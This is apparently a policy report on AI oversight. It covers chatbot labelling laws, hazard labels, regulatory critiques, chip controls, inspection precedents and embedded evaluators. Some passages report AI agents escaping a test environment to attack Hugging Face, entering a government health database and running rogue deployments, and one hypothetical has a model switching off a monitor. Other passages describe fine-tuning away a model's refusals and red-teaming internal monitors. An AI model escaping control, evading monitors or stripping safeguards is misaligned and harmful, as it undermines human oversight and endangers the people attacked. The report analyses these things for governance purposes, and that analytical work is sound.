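New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, and Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and also requires extra notices for users the operator knows are minors (Davis Polk, *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*). California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah have chatbot disclosure laws that are not specific to companions, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).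 Since July 2026, Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

Most of these notices are weak warnings, because users learn that no human is answering but not what could go wrong. California comes closest to a danger label, because its companion law also makes operators tell users that these chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The twelve companion laws also require providers to have a procedure for detecting when a user talks about suicide or self-harm and referring that person to a crisis service. This fits the ISO/IEC ranking, in which protective measures come before information for users.

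Watermarks on AI-generated content serve a different purpose from hazard labels. A watermark shows where a picture or video came from, so a harmless cartoon gets the same one as a fake video of a politician. A country could require watermarks on every AI-generated image and still have no way to tell people which AI systems are dangerous.

### What a labelling scheme needs

A working danger label needs a criterion for which systems get it, someone to classify them, a place for the mark, a reader who can act on it, a duty to display it, and a way to update it. No existing scheme has all six in a form that would suit a dangerous frontier model.

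| Scheme | Criterion | Who classifies | Place and reader | Duty to display | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's sign | A "dangerous" AI | Not set out | Not set out | None | Not set out |
| Sandberg's signs | Type and size of threat | Not set out | On or near the object, for anyone close by | None | Not set out |
| Data Hazard Labels | Eleven kinds of concern | Mostly the researchers | Papers and posters, for other researchers | None | Researchers review them during the project |
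| Hazard identifiers | Known faults | The company, for now | System card, for buyers and their software | None | New card with each fix |
| AILuminate | Share of bad answers | MLCommons | Published results, for buyers and developers | None, but rules for anyone who advertises a result | New versions of the test |
| AI Safety Levels | Capability thresholds | Anthropic | Company documents, mainly for its own staff | Voluntary | Revisions of the policy |
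| Companion chatbot laws | Type of product | The provider, under the law's definition | In the conversation, for users | Legal | Reminders in some states |

Only the chatbot laws create a legal duty, and their criterion is the easiest to apply, since recognising a companion chatbot usually requires no laboratory test. Schemes that try to measure danger are voluntary, and a company with a bad grade has good reason not to show it.

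Under AILuminate's rules, companies that advertise their results must give the version of the benchmark and state prominently that results from withdrawn versions are obsolete. Anyone who changes a tested system must present it as untested. A company that breaks the rules may lose the right to use the benchmark's trademarks or face a permanent ban, but these penalties don't affect companies that never asked for a grade.

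It is also hard to find readers who can act on a hazard label. Someone who sees a warning on a companion chatbot can close the app, but the victims of a cyberattack planned with an AI model never see the model's label. The attacker does see it, and a warning about the model's hacking skills might encourage them to use it. For the worst dangers, the useful readers are employers, large customers and the websites that host models, because they can refuse to use or distribute a model. Software could do some of this reading for them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want system cards in a format that software can check, so that a company could block the launch of any product with a known hazard and no recorded response to it.

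### One model in four places

Suppose a developer tests a language model as a chatbot on its website, with filters on the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the chatbot earns a grade of "Very Good" on AILuminate. Without the filters and its training to refuse, the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so the developer also agrees to display a hazard symbol.

Both marks can go next to the chat box on the website, where every visitor sees them. The grade is valid only while the model's weights, safety features and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) are the same as in the test. If the developer later rewrites the system prompt, it has to present the chatbot as untested. The website is the easiest place to keep a label accurate, because a web page takes minutes to change. But people who use the same model through another company's app see only what that company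 chooses to display.

Next, a manufacturer builds the model into a robot that carries laundry around a hospital. A mark would most obviously go on the robot's casing, where patients and visitors will see it. The AILuminate grade no longer applies, because the manufacturer has written its own system prompt and the test covered written answers, not arm movements. The biological symbol is still accurate but useless to a patient in a corridor. Sandberg's sign for autonomous devices would be better, because a patient who sees it can step aside, and it stays accurate as long as the robot can start moving by itself. However, a printed sign doesn't change when the software is updated. Sandberg suggested radio tags that a "danger detector" could read. A tag might solve the problem if it linked to an online record that the manufacturer kept current.

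The developer then releases the weights. The marks can now go on the download page and in the documentation, where people who download the model may read them. Customers of an app built on the model won't see them unless the app's maker passes them on. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that documentation is incomplete for more than half the repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The grade is now out of date because the tested system included filters that are not part of the download. Ghosh and colleagues advise people who run open models to use the whole system, filters included, but nobody can make them do so. The hazard symbol is still accurate because the model has the same knowledge as before.

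Someone can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests and upload it under a new name. If they copy the original model's page, its "Very Good" label will appear on a model that will answer almost anything. If they delete the labels, the next user gets no warning. The website hosting the file can recognise an exact copy of a known model by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. To catch altered copies, the site would have to compare models more closely or test every upload.

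If someone restored the hazard symbol, it would probably still be accurate, because the extra training removed the model's refusals but not its knowledge. A label for what a model can do is therefore more likely to stay accurate after the model is copied and altered than a grade for how it behaves. But it can still miss new dangers. Someone else might take a model that never needed a symbol and train it on dangerous material, and its download page would still show no symbol.

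## The case against standing oversight and labels

Review boards, regulators and danger labels all depend on someone being able to identify dangerous systems. Some critics doubt that anyone can define such systems well enough, and expect the attempt to do more harm than good. Others accept that the danger is real but think inspections and warnings are far too weak a response.

### Vague rules and powerful officials

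Proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces further improvements, show how hard it is to write the definitions. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, who writes the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, asks whether the term would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear answer, Lorica isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

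Yampolskiy faced a similar question about review boards when a reader on an online forum asked him where narrow AI ends and AGI begins. He answered that a system is narrow if nobody can switch it to another kind of task without redesigning it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could never learn to sort mail by being shown how. By that test, today's general-purpose chatbots would not count as narrow, so they would face restrictions. Labels have the same problem, because a warning that applies to nearly every product doesn't help anyone choose between them.

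Lorica would rather use existing laws to govern AI in each sector. A banking regulator already knows what unfair lending looks like and can punish it without deciding whether the software behind it is a frontier model. Existing law can also apply to AI developers. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sues OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

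Bonta did not need a new AI law to bring this case, but he had to wait for an attack, and he may not win. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful about harm they could afford to pay for, but it has less effect on a risk so large that it would bankrupt them anyway. Other gaps, according to Lorica, are that it can be hard to tell whether a fault in the model or a mistake by the company that deployed it caused the harm, and that insurers have little history from which to price the risk.

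Another objection is that overseers could abuse their power. Another forum reader asked who would ensure that members of Yampolskiy's boards were trustworthy. The question matters more now, because whoever can forbid a frontier model can decide which companies have the strongest AI. Some of the evidence would be secret for security reasons, so outsiders could not always tell whether a refusal was sound or corrupt.

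Even honest officials may refuse clearance too often. Everyone will know if they clear a model that later helps cause a disaster, but if they delay one that would have helped find a new drug, the patients who miss out will never learn of it. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be stricter than the public interest requires. Deadlines, published orders and appeals, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would limit their power to refuse, but these safeguards help less when the evidence is classified.

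Lorica does not make this argument about power, and he supports some oversight. He expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts, but he also thinks companies should not evaluate their own work. He supports reports of serious incidents, access to internal models for independent testers, and short delays to finish safety tests. He objects mainly to broad bans and unclear categories, so his objections apply more to Yampolskiy and Fox's boards than to a body that tests models and collects incident reports.

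### The case for a halt

In November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop the leading companies from building more capable AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits argue that these companies do not understand how their systems work and cannot reliably control them. The companies keep making the systems more capable and expect them to start improving themselves soon. The nonprofits fear that people could then lose control permanently.

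If they are right, ordinary oversight would fail. An inspector can usually tell a company to fix a fault, but here nobody would know how to fix it. The company might instead train the model to pass the test without removing the fault. Regulators of aircraft and medicines also learn from accidents, but AI regulators could not if the first serious accident were irreversible. A danger label would be useless because people cannot avoid a system that has escaped human control.

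As evidence, the plaintiffs list the attack on Hugging Face and several later incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database. These incidents are good evidence that developers sometimes lose control of their agents, but weaker evidence that a loss of control would be permanent, because people regained control each time. The plaintiffs also cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, though this is a personal judgement rather than a measurement. They also cite a filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

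The plaintiffs use the same unfair competition law as Bonta. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They may be making this claim because private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the judge to bar more capable systems and to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

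A judge who granted the request would face Lorica's problem with definitions. The judge would have to specify in the order which tests determine whether a system is "more capable", and decide whether an agent that picks the best of fifty experiments is directing research.

A limit on computing power would be easier to define. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a worldwide halt and suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Such a limit would need inspectors with access to private data centres in every country. Supporters of a halt therefore still need an oversight body, one much more powerful than the regulators they consider too weak.

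### When rules cover only some developers

Sceptics of regulation agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that rules for only some developers will fail because the work will move elsewhere. The sceptics conclude that such rules would only let less careful developers get ahead, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the rules must cover the whole world. The nonprofits' lawsuit is open to the same objection because the order they want would bind only American companies.

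The argument succeeds only if someone outside the rules can do the same work and will catch up soon, and if the time gained before then is worth little. Whether these conditions hold depends on the rule, because a company that must wait 30 days for a test is in a very different position from one that must stop for good.

American businesses already have substitutes for American models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests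 and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so a regulator that wanted to keep an unapproved model off the market would have no sale to block. It would also have trouble finding renamed copies built into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take six months.

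But a regulator could still make rules for the users. Airbnb and DoorDash, both large companies with offices in the United States, handed over their records when Congress asked. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the two committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. The list would show a buyer where a model came from but not how dangerous it is, and a criminal who downloaded the same model would ignore both measures.

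American companies chose Chinese models mainly for their price and flexibility. They were not avoiding a rule that required approval before release, because the United States had none. Their choices show that substitutes exist, but not that regulation would lead many more customers to switch.

### How much time a rule buys

The committees' most worrying example concerns cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools on its own. Users can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Holding back Mythos Preview kept this ability out of general circulation for five months.

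Other estimates of the gap are similar, though they depend on what researchers measure:

| Comparison | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
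| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) |

*How far behind are open models?*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, even by accident, so the private results may be more accurate.

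Suppose American developers stop permanently at their current level, while the best foreign developer is seven months behind and keeps up its pace. It will reach the American level in seven months and then pass it, so a halt in one country would delay the next, more dangerous level by only about seven months. Critics are right that this would be little to gain from a permanent halt.

A 30-day review before release would have a different result. If the developer keeps working on its next model during the review, each model reaches customers a month late, so the seven-month lead in released models shrinks to six and stays there. But if the developer has to stop that work during the review, it loses another month with every model. With six months of work on each model, the lead would be gone after seven models, or about four years. A body that reviewed internal use as well as releases would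 therefore need to be quick, or let some development continue during the review.

A few months' warning can be valuable if people act on it. Once software makers learn that a new model can find flaws in common software, they can repair many of them before a free model has the same ability. Five months is much less useful against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. It also does little for people who fear a permanent loss of control, unless researchers find a solution in that time.

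### Chip controls

The United States can slow foreign developers by restricting the chips they need. Those developers first got around its export controls by renting chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule in November to close that route (BIS 2026).

The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers use far more than that to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large customer's work between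 several buildings. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The same rule formally removes an export control category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The US government is therefore giving up a control on files that anyone can copy while tightening its control of chips, which it can count.

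The new rule may have a large effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. If all Chinese developers slowed by half, a seven-month gap would take about 14 months to close. But Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters a week after the rule took effect, and the time between releases is only a rough measure of progress.

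Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American models, a practice known as distillation, and American companies have become better at preventing it. The Business Times reports that their safeguards are partly why Z.AI's next flagship model, due in November, is late. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and these safeguards as a combined threat to the Chinese industry. This weakens the argument that work simply moves elsewhere, because a developer that learns from the leaders would probably slow down if the leaders did.

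However, controls also push developers to build more capable models with fewer resources. In November, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches systems about three or four times its size.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can do

An international inspectorate could in principle cover developers everywhere. The best-known precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and has about 180 member states. Most of its inspections follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The inspectors measure the material, examine the accounts, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice if a country diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched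 uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The countries with the most dangerous nuclear programmes have the fewest obligations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their weapons, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but never joined the treaty, so inspectors see only some of their facilities. Neither the United States nor China joined the 21-country call for testing, and an AI inspectorate without them would have a similar gap.

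The IAEA has also missed secret work in a country that belonged to the treaty. In the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium at undeclared ones. They learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then wrote the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites and lets them take environmental samples. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

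In 1992, measurements by IAEA inspectors suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot force it to comply. The United States and China can both veto the council's decisions, so an AI inspectorate that relied on the council could not force either country to comply.

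Even so, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections are one reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making the nuclear material.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has wider membership and stronger powers on paper. Its treaty, in force since 1997, binds 193 countries, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, but none has ever done so.

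Most of the OPCW's failures involve weapons that countries did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

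Novichok agents were not on the OPCW's lists of chemicals at the time, but using them as weapons was still illegal. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends for a prohibited purpose, and uses lists only to decide what inspectors check. An AI law could similarly ban certain harms broadly and keep a narrower, regularly updated list of systems to inspect. That would partly answer Lorica's objection, because a mistake in the list would weaken the inspections but not make the harm legal.

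AI is harder to inspect than either uranium or nerve agents:

| | Highly enriched uranium | Nerve agents | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, if a country declares it | Yes | Only the copies they know about |
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No, but a skilled chemist can make more | No | Yes, often within hours |
| What traces does it leave? | Radioactive particles | Chemical residue | Heat and heavy use of electricity | Almost none |
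| Does it have peaceful uses? | A few | The ingredients have many | Most uses are peaceful | Most uses are peaceful |

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect copying by checking the accounts for a shortfall, as they can detect uranium theft. A model with three trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Even an inspector who watches a company delete its copy cannot prove that no other copy exists.

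Large groups of chips are the closest thing in AI to a uranium enrichment plant, because few companies can make the chips and a data centre that holds 100,000 of them is hard to hide. But finding the chips would not show inspectors whether they are training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather, whereas uranium enriched to 90% is itself a sign of a weapons programme. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing, which companies and armies would want to keep secret. They would also have to find out who is renting the chips, because the customer may be in another country.

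### Whether few developers can do the work

Supporters of oversight reply that the work cannot easily move elsewhere because very few developers can do it. When a forum reader worried that some random country would ignore the rules, Yampolskiy answered that such countries do not develop cutting-edge technology and that the same superpowers always do.

The evidence supports him on the newest models. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule for five or six American companies would therefore cover the models most likely to have a new dangerous ability.

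A large lead in funding does not keep followers far behind, however. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times the $12.4 billion invested in China, yet the best American model was only 2.7% ahead. The investment figures leave out the Chinese state's support, and a small difference in score can represent months of work. Still, these results give little reason to think that a developer needs an American budget to come close.

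The most advanced models also keep improving, while the skill needed to do a particular kind of harm stays about the same. Suppose a model needs a certain level of skill to help a novice break into a hospital's network. The first model with that skill will probably come from one of a few large companies. About half a year later, an equally skilled model may be free to download, and anyone with a copy could threaten the hospital, however well a regulator supervises the newest models. The committees give an early example from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

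Oversight of a few companies can give early warning of such a danger and some months to prepare for it. After that, safety depends on defences such as repaired software, or on persuading developers of open-weight models not to release the most dangerous ones. The Chinese government may have its own reasons to want those models withheld. The House Homeland Security Committee says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

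## What an oversight body would have to do

An oversight body can give early warning of a dangerous model only if it hears about the model in time, can examine it properly and finishes before its release. Most proposals contain little detail about this work. The example of an imaginary model shows what the work would involve for a body with all four powers: to advise, require disclosure, inspect and forbid.

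### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, gives it to its own engineers in April and plans to sell it from 1 July.

| Step | Power the body needs | Staff | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | To define which models need review | A few experts on training methods | Planned computing power, early test scores |
| Notice | To fine developers that report late | Case officers | Dates of training, internal use and release |
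| Access | To enter the company, demand records and question staff | Engineers with security clearance | The model without its safeguards, training and monitoring records |
| Testing | To take more time if the developer causes delays | Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and AI behaviour | The developer's own results, the software around the model |
| Decision | To approve, set conditions or refuse | A panel that did not run the tests | Test results, the developer's reply, a written rule |
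| Appeal | None, because someone else must be able to overrule it | Outside judges with clearance | The whole file, including the secret parts |
| Monitoring | To demand incident reports and reopen the case | Investigators | Incidents, updates, new uses |

A rule based on computing power would bring the model under review in January, before anybody knows what it can do. Test scores could later decide how thorough the review should be. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats registers of frontier models as part of what governments need to make and apply rules. The body would also have to define when an update becomes a new model. Otherwise the developer could present the model as version 4.1 of one that had already passed review.

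The oversight body has to be told about the model before April, when the engineers start using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, well before the final version that outsiders usually test. A model in internal use might also tamper with its successor, or start a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without people's knowledge or permission. If the body first heard about the model in June, these things could already have been happening for two months. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have a handful of developers report regularly and confidentially on how far AI is automating their research. These reports would also cover models that are never sold.

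In May the evaluators start work inside the company. They need a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals don't prevent them from testing its knowledge. They also need to know how the company monitors the model, since a gap in monitoring can matter as much as a fault in the model. Today a US agency could request all this but not require it. According to a Hoover Institution paper, President Trump's June order on voluntary reviews rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing.

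Testers then have to examine the product as well as the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). She also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Time is another difficulty, because under OpenAI's June blueprint a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that the testing agency's capacity limits how strong such a requirement can be. If the deadline were 30 June and the testers were still busy with a competitor's model, the developer could start selling its own on 1 July without a finished review. A fairer rule would pause the deadline whenever the developer was late with documents, and let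 the oversight body extend it once for its own delays.

The body would need a written decision rule that covers uncertain results. Suppose it refuses any model that makes novices more than twice as likely to succeed at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment. In a trial, 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model, and 38 of another 100 succeed with it. The model makes success 1.9 times as likely, but with groups this small the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3. The model would therefore fail if the developer had to prove that the figure is below two, but pass if the body had to prove that it is above two.

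Anthropic and the evaluation group METR have already disagreed over a case like this. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both sides had seen the private figures, so more data alone might not have settled the question. The rule would have had to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt.

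The body could also approve a model with conditions. It might let the developer sell filtered access to the model but not publish the weights, or limit the model's biological abilities to laboratories whose identity the developer has checked. The developer has to take such conditions seriously only if the body can refuse approval. The AI Now Institute attributes the influence of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over drug companies to its ability to keep their products off the market.

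If the body refuses to approve a model, the developer should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision and can read the secret evidence. They would need to decide within weeks, because after six months the model would be out of date and winning the appeal would do the developer little good. If only developers could appeal, nobody could challenge a careless approval, so an official who wanted to avoid disputes would approve too much.

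Suppose the body approves the model, and in September an agent built on it breaks into a supplier's database. Somebody must decide whether the developer has to report this. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, "reportable incident" still has no settled definition. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI informed the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with US state laws, which may be poorly equipped for such events. The body also needs the power to reopen the case, because by September the developer may have given the model new tools that nobody had tested in May.

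### Five questions about the design

The Council on Foreign Relations article on a FINRA-style body treats the choice of institution as the easy part. It raises five unresolved questions, which a government regulator would also face to some degree.

Industry funding raises questions about an oversight body's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA relies on the public majority on its board for independence, but those members' interests can shift over time, and the board's priorities can shift with them.

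The body would raise national security concerns because it would learn things about dangerous abilities that foreign governments would like to know. Legitimacy is a separate problem. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body paid for by American companies as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust it either if it tests for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. That concern is fair, but to measure inequality as well as cyberattacks, the body would need far more staff and would finish fewer reviews on time.

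The article treats access and talent as a single question. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. The authors expect skilled testers to be even scarcer, both inside and outside government. The last question is measurement. Models become too capable for existing tests, published results often leave out the margin of error, and a certificate describes a system that may change the next week. There is also no agreed process for changing how a company deploys its model in response to a finding.

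The article's main remedy is to separate three jobs from the start, in both organisation and funding: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, providing testing equipment, and carrying out evaluations. The organisation that sets the definitions would take no money from AI companies. The industry, perhaps through MLCommons, would pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. In a Lawfare podcast about the proposal, co-author Vinh Nguyen argued for independent evaluation so that governments and the public have information closer to what the companies have.

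For the imaginary model, this would mean that the people who set the limit at "twice as likely" had no financial reason to prefer three times. The separation is weaker for equipment, because companies would pay for the software that evaluators share. If that software misses a type of attack, every evaluator who relies on it will miss it too. Separation also doesn't give evaluators access to the companies.

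### Why access matters most

Every later step depends on access. Without it, evaluators test the version the company chose, the panel bases its decision on those results, and the judges in an appeal read the same incomplete file. People with deeper access have already found problems that outsiders could not have found. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities.

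An evaluator that depends on companies for access also has a reason to go easy on them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the project without the public hearing about it. METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies. It rarely contested redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its findings.

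Since then, evaluators have moved into the offices of two companies, on considerably different terms. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic had made a similar promise, and in October *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work there. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

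| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo | Transluce, but nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
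| Who may redact | Anthropic, within preset categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for non-public information |
| Who may delay | No such right reported | OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| May evaluators say how redactions affected their conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of the preset categories. This gives the company a conflict of interest, though METR can tell readers that something important is missing.

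Conversations with staff show the difference in access most clearly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list tells Apollo that a model switched off a monitor in April. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the details, so the engineer cannot talk to the evaluators about it without also talking to management. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

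Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. In a dispute, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the unredacted report, so at least one group with authority over the company can read the evidence. But a public inspector would not look independent if its last appeal were to the board of the company it inspected.

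The other two arrangements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but does not think it keeps Altman's promise.

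OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but the early signs are poor. Apollo had set out to examine training, testing and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

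Only a law could guarantee access to an unwilling developer. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### The secrecy problem

An oversight body becomes more attractive to spies as its access improves. FINRA's examiners have never produced a national security secret, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with access to every leading model before release would be among the world's most valuable targets for espionage.

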